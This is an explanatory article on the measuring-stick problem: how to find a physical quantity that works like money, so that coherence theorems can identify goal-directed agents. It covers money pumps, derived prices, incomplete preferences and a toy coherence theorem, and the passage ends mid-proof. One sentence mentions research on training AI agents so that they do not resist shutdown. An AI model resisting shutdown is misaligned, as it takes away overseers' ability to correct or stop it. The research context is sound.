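# The measuring-stick problem: finding a physical measure of resources for models of goal-directed agents

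## The problem and the concepts it needs

The measuring-stick problem is the open question of how to find what works like money for an agent, given only a physical description of the world. It belongs to the theory of agency, the study of when a system counts as pursuing goals and how an observer could work out what those goals are. The field takes its main tools from economics and decision theory, where coherence theorems link consistent or non-wasteful choice to maximizing a quantity called utility, though philosophers dispute whether the best-known of these theorems establish that link. The arguments usually assume that the chooser has something like money, which it can spend and would rather not waste. John Wentworth named the problem in 2022 in his essay sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*.

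In his example, a buyer holds a pepperoni pizza and will pay $1 to swap it for mushroom, another $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and another $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three trades the buyer has the pepperoni pizza again and $3 less. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) had used a version in which the buyer pays one penny for the first swap and makes the other two for free. The buyer still ends up a penny poorer, so one paid swap is enough to turn circular preferences into a loss.

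To be safe from such losses, the buyer needs to rank the toppings and pay only to move up the ranking. Any of the six possible strict orders will do. Numbers can then represent the chosen order, say 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for anchovy. A utility function is a rule of this kind, which gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is any way things could turn out that the agent might care about, here the topping on the plate.

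The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent values an apple at 1 unit, an orange at 2 and a plum at half a unit. Someone offers to take one apple from the agent and toss a fair coin, giving an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent accepts. Multiplying every utility by two, or adding a million to each, would change none of the agent's choices. The units therefore mean nothing by themselves, and an observer who wants to compare one step in utility with another has to find a scale outside the utility function.

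### What money does in the argument

An observer can infer the pizza buyer's preferences from the trades, without asking. Economists call this method revealed preference, and Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938. It works only when several options are open, since taking the only thing on offer reveals nothing. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* uses a simple version, in which an agent locally prefers topping A to topping B if it takes the A slice when offered both. Under Wentworth's stricter definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it gives up resources to get from Y to X. The added requirement matters when the "agent" might be any physical system, because a marble at a fork in a track also "takes" one branch and would meet the simpler definition. The resource need not be money. Arbital's entry also allows for the time and effort of reaching across the table, which suggests that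 the argument depends on the role money plays rather than on money itself.

Three preferences that run in a circle cannot form an order, so on paper the problem is visible without any payment. The payment adds a loss that an observer can point to. This gives some content to the claim that the buyer has gone wrong, despite the familiar complaint that any behaviour maximizes something. Once the $3 is gone, either the buyer has no utility function over toppings, or more money is not better for this buyer when the toppings are the same. A buyer who enjoys swapping for its own sake might still have a utility function over the whole history of swaps, but that function would rank a different set of outcomes.

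Avoiding such losses is called Pareto optimality. A result is Pareto optimal when no available alternative gives more of one good without giving less of another. Yudkowsky's example of failure is a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her result is not Pareto optimal, because without trading she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. No fixed price of oranges in apples fits all her trades, since she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and at three. This conclusion assumes only that apples have some positive value to her, however much she likes oranges, but a physical description of Alice does not contain that assumption.

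Wentworth identifies two properties that let money serve this purpose. First, more money is better, all else equal; otherwise the buyer would be no worse off for the missing $3. Second, amounts of money add, so three payments of $1 come to $3, and a payment made in one decision can offset a gain made in another. He calls anything with both properties a measuring stick of utility. A literal ruler has the same two properties, since a bigger number indicates a greater distance and distances along a straight line add up.

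A centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler, but most people get less out of an extra dollar the more dollars they already have. The two conditions allow this, because they require the amounts to add, not the satisfaction they bring. If a buyer will pay at most $1 to switch from pepperoni to mushroom and at most $5 to switch from mushroom to anchovy, we can infer that they like anchovy most and pepperoni least, and that the second switch matters more to them. To conclude that it matters five times as much, we must also assume that a dollar is worth about the same to the buyer throughout.

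Unlike a ruler's reading, a resource's value to an agent also depends on who holds it. A dollar in a rival's account can leave the agent worse off than if the dollar did not exist. Strictly, then, "more is better" applies only to resources under the agent's own control, and defining that control requires first deciding where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins.

The conditions also exclude some things we would ordinarily call resources. A screwdriver is useful for many ends, but turning a screw barely wears it out, so the act reveals little or nothing about what its owner would give up to have the screw turned. Understanding is a harder case. A person with no money or allies might know exactly how to design, fund and build what they have in mind, and be very likely to succeed once they start. Much of that person's power lies in what they know, and they will soon exchange some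 of that knowledge for money and help. But knowledge does not obviously add, since a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Understanding can therefore serve as a measuring stick only if someone finds a way to measure it that does not count duplicates twice.

### The problem as Wentworth posed it

Suppose we have a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. It contains only states and the rules by which each state leads to the next, with no labels such as "money", "fuel" or "person". Wentworth asks what program we could run on the simulation to find all the resources in it. He then asks what nontrivial conclusions those resources would let us draw about the utility functions for which they serve as a measuring stick. Without the second question, a program could satisfy the first by printing a list of quantities unrelated to anybody's goals.

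He also requires the definition to come from the physics, with no notion of agents built in at the start. The aim is to apply the coherence theorems to a system to learn whether it is an agent, and an easy definition of a resource, such as "whatever agents compete for", would assume the answer.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Agency in Physics* (2020) that any statement about what happens if an agent acts on a system can be translated into one about what happens if the system interacts in a certain way. Compressing a gas raises its temperature, whether a person decides to push a piston or wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside. Physical laws already have this conditional form, "whenever A, then B" or "whenever A, then B with some probability". The conditionals that revealed preference relies on (what would the buyer do if someone offered mushroom?) can therefore be restated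 as conditionals about physical encounters, with no mention of an agent. But the restated versions don't indicate which encounters are offers, or which of the many quantities that change in them is the price. For Rovelli, the agent in a given account is just the system whose physical links that account ignores.

The buyer in the pizza story has a clear boundary, since offers arrive one at a time and payment leaves through a wallet. This hides a related difficulty. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, meaning that she is made of the same kind of parts as her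 environment, is smaller than it, can reason about and alter herself, and has no fixed channels for observations and actions. Every agent in a simulated physics is in Emmy's position, which complicates the idea of choice as well as the idea of a resource. The phrase "resources under the agent's control" assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, but the data don't include one.

### What a solution would give

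The first benefit of a physical measure of resources would be a test of agency that some systems fail. Such tests are harder to find than one might expect. On some views in the literature, any interacting physical system is an agent. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) notes that it is counterintuitive to call two electrons agents, and more so to call one electron an agent. The paper's minimal definition excludes some of the systems that those views admit.

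Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo make a more formal attempt in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They model a physical system as a machine whose internal state changes probabilistically in response to inputs. They pair it with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the true state of affairs is hidden and actions earn rewards. One can then check whether the machine's states behave like beliefs about the hidden state, updated as evidence comes in, and whether its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. If both conditions hold, Biehl and Virgo propose to call the pair of system and problem an agent. The check is not trivial, but the interpreter supplies the rewards as part of the decision problem, and Biehl and Virgo note that someone may also have to choose beforehand which part of the universe counts as the system. A measuring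 stick would take away some of the interpreter's freedom over goals, because the system would have to be economical with a quantity that the physics had fixed in advance, whatever goal the interpreter credits it with.

The second return would be a limit on how strongly a system can steer the world, and stating it takes two ideas from information theory. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals the smallest average number of bits, or yes-or-no digits, that a record of the system's state requires:

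H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) explains the saving with Morse code, which spends a single dot on the common letter "e" and four signs on the rare "q". KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is the average number of extra bits one pays for recording draws from P with a code designed for Q.

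A marble that is equally likely to be in any of a box's 16 slots has an entropy of 4 bits. If someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, so that the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots along the lower edge, the entropy drops to 2 bits. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log₂(16/4), also 2 bits, and Wentworth would describe the tipping as two bits of optimization. Reversing the comparison makes the divergence infinite, because the four-slot distribution gives zero probability to twelve of the slots where the marble could originally be. The number of bits therefore depends on how we assume the marble behaves when nobody interferes.

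Wentworth expects the two returns to go together. All else equal, systems that waste less of the measuring stick should be able to apply more bits of optimization, much as a firm that wastes less cash can build more. He describes the case for this as intuitive and qualitative, not mathematical, and the pizza argument does not prove it.

### Criteria for a proposed measuring stick

His two conditions, his two questions and his restriction yield five criteria for judging any candidate.

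1. More is better: an agent does at least as well with more of the quantity under its control, all else equal, for a wide range of goals.
2. Amounts add, across separate holdings and across separate decisions.
3. The quantity is computable from physics. Someone who has the low-level states and laws, and no other knowledge of the world, could in principle calculate it.
4. The definition assumes no agent, and so does not smuggle in the boundary or the preferences that it should help to find.
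5. It is informative about goals: what a system pays in it narrows down which utility functions the system could have.

Money does well on the first, second and fifth criteria and fails the other two, since a banknote is money only because people accept it. The number of particles in a region has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is additive, and a program can compute it without referring to any agent, but there is no reason to expect systems with goals to want more particles or to give them up in exchange for other things.

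Negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum (2 bits for the marble in the tipped box), might do better on all five. In the 2021 essay, Wentworth had already guessed that it could serve as a universal resource in place of dollars. The negentropies of independent systems add, and negentropy is defined without reference to an agent, though calculating it takes a probability distribution as well as a list of states. The essay leaves open whether more negentropy is better for agents with very different goals, and whether using it up reveals those goals.

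## What coherence theorems prove when a resource is given

Coherence theorems prove very little about a system unless a resource is given, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A rock, for example, has the highest possible utility under a function that assigns 1 to the outcome in which it sits exactly where it is and 0 to every other outcome. Rohin Shah gave a general recipe in a 2018 essay on coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Suppose we know a system's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after any possible history. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't. The policy then scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can score higher. The recipe works just as well for a robot that twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*,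 a summary by the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar point about observed behaviour. Whatever an agent has done so far, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

The same trick can make circular trades look consistent. *On expected utility* (Joe Carlsmith, 2022) points out that if "an apple at the start" and "an apple at the end" count as different outcomes, then paying to trade an apple away and back again is not circular. Carlsmith thinks the trick confuses two questions. The first is whether a given physical system has preferences over a given set of options, and how we could tell. The second is whether every set of preferences fits some utility function, and the answer is no, because circular preferences fit none. The rock is troubling only because the first question is open, and Carlsmith does not answer it.

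He does offer an intuition about a man who twitches at random. Suppose the man were outside the world and had two buttons, one to create a world where he twitches in exactly this way and one to create a world where he is healthy. The man would not reliably press the first. Nobody can run that test on a bacterium or a simulated world. Somebody could instead observe what a system gives up, provided they have fixed which resource to count and which outcomes the system gets in exchange. That test excludes Shah's function, which ranks actions and histories, because it allows only rankings of the chosen outcomes and amounts of the chosen resource.

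### The money pump as an argument

The pizza cycle in the previous section is the simplest such test, and philosophers call it a money pump. The argument assumes that the buyer will pay something for whatever they strictly prefer, keeps the same preferences throughout, judges each offer on its own, and is worse off with less money and the same pizza. A buyer with circular preferences who meets all four conditions can lose money for nothing.

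Critics have mostly attacked the middle step of this argument. A buyer who sees the third trade coming can turn down the first, and perhaps nobody is offering such trades. Carlsmith raises the same objections to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose betting odds are inconsistent. The second objection is weaker. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from Steve Omohundro in which someone with circular preferences among three cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides, even though nobody is trying to exploit them.

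Foresight does protect the buyer, but this weakens the objection, because a buyer who avoids the loss by refusing a trade they claim to want is no longer acting on their circular preferences. An observer who looks only at payments would never attribute those preferences to them.

The money pump argument establishes at most an order of outcomes. It also does not address preferences with gaps, where the agent declines to rank some options. To learn how much one thing matters to the agent relative to another, an observer needs trade-offs between goods, and a stronger result covers these.

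### From no waste to prices

Suppose a system faces several decisions, numbered k, and that the amounts of several goods matter, numbered i. At decision k the system takes an option aₖ, which changes its stock of good i by uᵢₖ(aₖ). The change is negative where the option uses the good up. Since amounts add, the total change in good i is

uᵢ = Σₖ uᵢₖ(aₖ)

A five-step proof shows that if the totals are Pareto optimal, there are prices Pᵢ, none negative and at least one positive, such that the system's choices together maximize Σᵢ Pᵢuᵢ.

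1. Treat each combination of choices as a point whose coordinates are the totals it produces, and let S be the set of all the points the system could have reached. Pareto optimality means that no point of S has more of every good than the chosen point.
2. Suppose S is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region with more of every good is convex too, and the two don't overlap. A standard theorem of geometry then guarantees a flat surface between them. With two goods the surface is a straight line that touches S at the chosen point.
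3. A flat surface consists of the points where Σᵢ Pᵢxᵢ equals some constant c. Every point of S gives c or less, and every point in the better region gives c or more. No price can be negative, because the better region extends without limit towards more of each good, and a negative price would eventually pull the sum below c.
4. The chosen point lies on the surface, so it gives exactly c, which is the most that any point of S can give.
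5. The sum Σᵢ Pᵢuᵢ splits into one part for each decision. If a choice at one decision doesn't change the options at another, each decision must maximize its own part, and all of them use the same prices.

A measuring stick depends on the last step, which lets an observer compare what an agent gives up in one decision with what it gives up in another. Doubling every price changes nothing, so we can set the price of energy at 1 and express every other price in units of energy.

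For an example, take a system that pays 3 units of energy for 1 unit of water at decision A, and at decision B refuses to pay 2 units of energy for 1 of water. Accepting the offer at A means that water is worth at least 3 units of energy to it. Refusing at B means that water is worth at most 2. No price fits both. If the system had reversed both choices it would have had the same water and 1 more unit of energy. There are four ways to answer the two offers:

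| Choices | Energy | Water | Prices of water, in energy, that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 2 or less |
| Accept only B | −2 | +1 | 2 to 3 |
| Accept both | −5 | +2 | 3 or more |
| Accept only A | −3 | +1 | none |

Only one pattern in four fails, so this is a weak test, but it gets harder quickly as offers are added. With ten offers of a unit of water at ten different prices, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and only 11 avoid waste, because the system must accept none, all, or only the cheapest few. A system that answered at random would pass about once in 93 tries. The rock still passes, since it buys nothing, which is consistent with placing a very low value on water. It would fail only if it refused free water. Passing therefore means much less when a system never pays than when it pays on some occasions and refuses on others.

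Prices can also represent beliefs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a farmer who wants only apples and doesn't know whether the soil is normal or odd. On normal soil, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On odd soil, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. "Apples if the soil is normal" and "apples if the soil is odd" can be treated as two goods. A farmer who tosses a fair coin between the crops averages 5 of the first and 2.5 of the second, and the line that touches S at that point has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities of 1/3 for normal soil and 2/3 for odd soil. This is a small case of the Complete Class Theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

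Someone can ignore their own beliefs without wasting anything. Suppose the farmer is 99% sure that the soil is normal and plants only carrots. They expect 0.05 apples when they could have expected 9.9. Yet the plan is Pareto optimal, because no other plan does as well on the odd soil. The theorem lets an observer describe the farmer as if they held some set of beliefs, but it can't show that the farmer actually holds them.

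### Where the derivation can fail

Whether the system in the water example wastes anything depends on what it could have known. Suppose that at A it can't tell whether a cheaper offer will follow. Paying 3 guarantees it water, while waiting gets it water only if B turns up. Neither plan is better in every circumstance, so buying at A isn't wasteful. Refusing B isn't wasteful either if the system needs only one unit of water. Wentworth's condition for waste allows for this, since it requires that the system could have reached the same state for less in all possible worlds.

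The derivation extends to decisions that rest on different information. The choice that a system makes on seeing some piece of evidence has to maximize expected utility given that evidence. Otherwise a different choice would improve matters in exactly the cases where the evidence appears and leave the others alone. (That requires the choice to have no effect on cases where the evidence doesn't appear.)

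Additivity matters just as much. Suppose the energy at A is sunlight, which the system can't store, and the energy at B is charge in a battery. Refusing the offer at A would save nothing for B, because the sunlight would be lost. Sunlight and charge are therefore separate goods. The trade that looked wasteful uses 3 units of sunlight and the alternative uses 2 units of charge, so neither is clearly better. If a unit of charge is worth two of sunlight, then any value of water between 3 and 4 units of sunlight fits both of the system's choices. Energy saved in one decision must be available in the next, so adding up joules on a meter is not enough.

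Splitting goods like this can bring the triviality objection back. Carlsmith describes someone who stabs a pencil into their own eye on sitting down at a desk. If the possible worlds include one in which gods reward exactly this, the act is Pareto optimal, because every other plan does worse in that world. Adding enough strange worlds makes any behaviour Pareto optimal. The theorem has content when there are few goods and many decisions. If an observer keeps adding goods to avoid concluding that a system is wasteful, eventually no behaviour will count as waste and there will be nothing left to test.

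The second step of the proof assumed that S is convex, but it often isn't. Suppose a system must choose between 10 units of energy and no water, 10 of water and no energy, and 4 of each. The third option is Pareto optimal, but no prices make it the most valuable option. At equal prices of 1 per unit, it is worth 8 and the other two are worth 10 each. At unequal prices, it falls further behind the better of the two. One common repair is to let the system toss a coin between the extremes, which gives it 5 of each on average and so beats 4 of each. Another is to repeat the choice. If the system faces it a hundred times, it can take each extreme fifty times and get the same average without a coin.

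Real choices often come in units too large for either. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could swap the two and have two more survivors and $900,000 left over. To avoid this, he must act as if a life had a single price in dollars, although he doesn't care about dollars themselves and may never think of a figure. The price applies only to options that are small relative to his budget. He can't take one that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though that is only $2,000 a life. The price also isn't always unique. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, and there are no options in between,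 then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

A smaller gap, to which Carlsmith also alludes, is that the price of something the agent values can be zero. Suppose the best available combinations of two goods lie on a quarter circle. At the end where the agent gets only the first good, the only line tangent to the circle gives the second good a price of zero. If the options are instead a finite list and mixtures of them, positive prices always exist.

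### The choice of resource and the choice of outcomes

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's essay to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but argues that it overlooks a real connection between coherence and goals. Wentworth thought it wildly misleading to tell people that all behaviour is expected-utility maximization, because that holds only for uninteresting choices of resource and outcome, such as whole histories of the universe. He added that limited resources are everywhere and that even a bacterium has to use them efficiently, so the theorems make falsifiable predictions about it.

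Shah largely agreed. He accepts that the theorems have content if someone specifies a limited resource and assumes that the agent doesn't care how the resource gets used but does care about other things it can affect. He added that such assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system. He had been criticizing the more abstract inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system pursues goals", with no other premise. Wentworth called that a fair answer and thought the two of them basically aligned. Both accept that the content comes from the added assumptions. These are easy to make for a firm with a bank account, but making them for a simulated world with unfamiliar physics requires solving the measuring-stick problem.

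Selection is a good reason to expect efficient behaviour in some systems, since organisms that run in circles starve. But this holds only if the selecting process rewards later results, which the theorem doesn't establish.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo raises doubts about what counts as an outcome, and specifying a resource doesn't resolve them by itself. The standard theorems concern preferences between hypothetical options at one moment, whereas an observer sees behaviour over time. Ngo considers two ways to apply the theorems to such behaviour. If an outcome is the entire course of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return simply prefers courses of events that include round trips. If an outcome is the state of the universe at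 an instant, the round trip looks like a waste of $150, but this definition has other problems.

Defining goals only over snapshots of the world excludes some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. A single snapshot might not contain enough evidence to show whether they succeeded, since records vanish and people forge them. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just the last note while falsely believing that they played the rest. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots. Ngo also points out that the theorems don't require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he expects very capable agents to protect theirs.

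His deeper objection is that the traveller never gets back to the same state, because they are a little older and remember the journey. If every state is new, no sequence of choices can reveal a contradiction. We normally ignore such differences, so a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, but the theorems contain no rule for ignoring them. Ngo concludes that we would have to sort outcomes by the features that humans find important, and that the standard arguments would then no longer apply. He prefers an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the general argument.

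Ngo seems right that observed behaviour can't prove a system incoherent without an assumption about which differences matter. But behaviour can still support such an assumption. Suppose an observer guesses that a system cares about how much water it has and not about the time of day, then looks at its answers to ten offers. If the answers form one of the 11 efficient patterns out of 1,024, and include both purchases and refusals, the guess has passed a test it could easily have failed. If the pattern is inefficient, the observer can't tell whether the system is wasteful or the guess was wrong. In both cases the observer has to specify the set of outcomes, so a physical definition of resources would supply only half of what the theorems need.

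### Linear or merely increasing

Commenters on Wentworth's 2022 essay disagreed about how a measuring stick must relate to utility. One wanted a resource that trades in fixed proportion to utility, so that twice the amount traded would mean twice the gain in utility. Others objected that people's utility in money is closer to logarithmic, and thought it was enough that more of the resource is never worse. One of them thought this was what Wentworth meant by "additive", though additivity concerns only amounts of the resource.

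The prices in the sum Σᵢ Pᵢuᵢ are only the slope of a flat surface that touches the edge of S at the point the agent chose. The sum looks like a linear utility function, which may cause some of the confusion, but an agent that gets less and less out of extra energy still ends up at a point on the edge with such a surface. If it starts with twice as much energy, it may end up at a different point with different prices. Carlsmith similarly observes that the rate at which someone trades apples for oranges can change with how many of each they have, without any risk of waste. The agent needs a single rate only across offers that it could have traded against each other, not for its whole life.

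The exception is a derivation that gets its convexity from randomization, as with the coin toss. It requires the agent to care only about average amounts, which means that utility must be linear in those amounts. In the earlier choice between 10 units of energy, 10 of water, and 4 of each, suppose that energy and water are useful to the agent only in combination, and that its utility is the two amounts multiplied together. Then 4 of each gives 16 and either side of the coin gives 0, so the agent is right to refuse the coin, even though the coin's average is 5 of each. No prices fit this choice, although the agent has a valid utility function. When the convexity comes from many small decisions, the agent's value only has to increase with the amounts.

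But requiring only that more of the resource is never worse is slightly too weak. An agent with more energy than it could ever use loses nothing by giving some up, so we can't infer anything about what it wants from the amounts it gives up. More of the resource must be strictly better over the range in which the agent gives it up.

Suppose an agent holds 16 units of energy and its utility from energy is the base-2 logarithm of the amount, so that 16 units are worth 4, 8 are worth 3 and 4 are worth 2. Each halving of its energy lowers its utility by one unit. If the agent gives up any energy to move from Y to X, it ranks X above Y, whatever the shape of its utility curve.

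Comparing the sizes of improvements is harder. Starting with 16 units of energy, the agent would spend up to 8 on an improvement worth one unit of utility and up to 12 on an improvement worth two. It will spend more on the larger improvement, provided that energy is equally useful to it either way, but only 1.5 times as much for twice the utility. If the agent gets two improvements in succession, each worth one unit of utility, it will spend up to 8 units of energy on the first and only up to 4 on the second. An observer who forgot that the agent had less energy by then would think that whichever improvement came first mattered more.

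Small payments avoid most of this. If an agent with 1,600 units gives up 8 and then 4, the first payment lowers its utility about 1.99 times as much as the second, close to the 2 to 1 ratio of the payments. Carlsmith notes that betting arguments for probability often keep the stakes low for this reason. When payments are large, an observer has to know the agent's utility curve, and can infer it from how the agent chooses between gambles. This agent is indifferent between 8 units for certain and a fair coin toss between 4 and 16, so the step from 4 to 8 is worth as much to it as the step from 8 to 16. Enough such comparisons would trace the whole curve. This method works only if the agent maximizes expected utility and the observer knows what odds it assigns. In an unfamiliar physics, the observer would have to find the gambles and the odds as well as the resource.

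## Coherence theorems that use no resource

The best-known theorems about expected utility never mention a resource, which suggests that an observer might not need one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, starts from an agent's preferences between gambles. A utility function represents these preferences if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
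- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent that breaks one of these conditions has no such utility function, but the theorem doesn't imply that the agent loses anything.

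In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the same is true of every theorem people usually cite. People often claim that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy if we can't describe it as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

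Rohin Shah replied that nobody lists every assumption when putting a theorem into English, and offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then someone would have to pay it to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it excludes only circular preferences. Shah had already said that it assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. The theorem also reintroduces money as a resource. Shah and Thornley agree about what the theorems prove but disagree about how serious it is to leave out the completeness assumption when stating them.

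### Gaps in preferences

An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would make them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, yet adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as the egg and the same utility as the egg plus a dollar, although the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

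This test for a gap relies on something the observer knows the agent wants more of, here a dollar. Without it, an observer who sees the agent take the egg on some days and the album on others can't easily tell a gap from indifference.

An agent with gaps could be exploited through swaps it has no preference against. Suppose it has the perfect egg, and someone offers to swap the egg for the album and then the album for a scratched egg. If the agent accepts both swaps, it ends up with a worse egg. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may then still give up the perfect egg for the album, but it will not accept the scratched egg afterward.

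The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces B and C, where B is worse than A. The policy requires it to choose C, which conflicts with its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and an agent that saw both options coming would have taken A. Thornley later added an exception that lets an agent settle for something slightly worse than A if it turned down A for a gamble and lost.

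Philosophers had defended incomplete preferences before. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require completeness and proposes the choice rule Strong Maximality. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a dynamic rule for choosing among plans, meant to keep an agent with incomplete preferences from accepting sure losses or forgoing sure gains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes from this work that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximizer. Thornley has a practical interest in the question, since *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences so that they don't resist shutdown.

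Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents* that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

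John and David can both gain by signing a contract before the offers arrive. With some probability, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both.

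Thornley replied that the original loss came from considering one trade at a time. If the pair knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they could accept the anchovy without changing their preferences, and if they didn't know, they would have no reason to change them. Wentworth objected that agents can plan ahead and still not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble and compare the gamble with what it has.

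But there is disagreement about which gambles an agent with gaps may turn down. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of egg and album as the right, plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that the agent must prefer the left box in cases like this. The rival view is that it may take either.

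Gaps may also close over time, because each option that the agent turns down limits its later choices, and its behaviour gradually comes to resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. One critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspected that Petersen's rule just does all of this at the start. Thornley grants that preferences fill in as an agent makes a wide enough variety of decisions, but says this may take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the agent might swap the egg for the album, swap back, and refuse to swap again for the album plus a dollar. Another commenter pointed out that a maximizer who liked the egg best could make the same choices. An observer therefore can't tell from a single sequence of trades that an agent has gaps.

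The derivation of prices in the previous section did not assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent whose only preference is for more of each good will have no preference between some bundles. It must still choose as if it had prices if it wastes nothing and its options form a convex set. The derivation uses the amounts of the goods, and Thornley's agent has no such numbers.

### A theorem about final states

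Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) starts from behaviour instead of preferences, and involves no money, trades or adversaries. It uses a deterministic Markov decision process (MDP), in which a policy selects an action for every state and time step, and the current state and action determine the next state. Only the state at the final time T has any value. Wentworth proves that some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value. Every policy is optimal in that case, so calling the system a maximizer gives no information about its behaviour.

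For a small case, take a lever with three positions: left, middle and right. At each of two steps, a machine can move the lever to any position or leave it alone. Suppose the final positions are worth 3, 5 and 4. We find the best policy by working backwards from the end:

V(S, T) = v(S)

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), where S′ ranges over the states reachable from S in one step

Here v(S) is the value of S as a final state, and V(S, t) is the best final value that the machine can still reach from S at time t. At time 2 the positions have values 3, 5 and 4. At times 0 and 1 they all have value 5, because the machine can move the lever to the middle from any position in one step. A machine that never moves the lever ends with 5 if the lever starts in the middle but only 3 or 4 if it starts elsewhere, so its policy isn't optimal for these values.

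It is not optimal for any other unequal values either. Staying on the left when the other two positions are available is optimal only if left is worth at least as much as each of them. The same is true of the middle and the right, so all three must be worth the same.

The general proof has five steps.

1. A policy is optimal for given final values if and only if it always moves to a state whose V is as high as any it could reach.
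2. Suppose both A and B are reachable from each of two states, and the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, V(A, t) is at least V(B, t) and V(B, t) is at least V(A, t), so they are equal.
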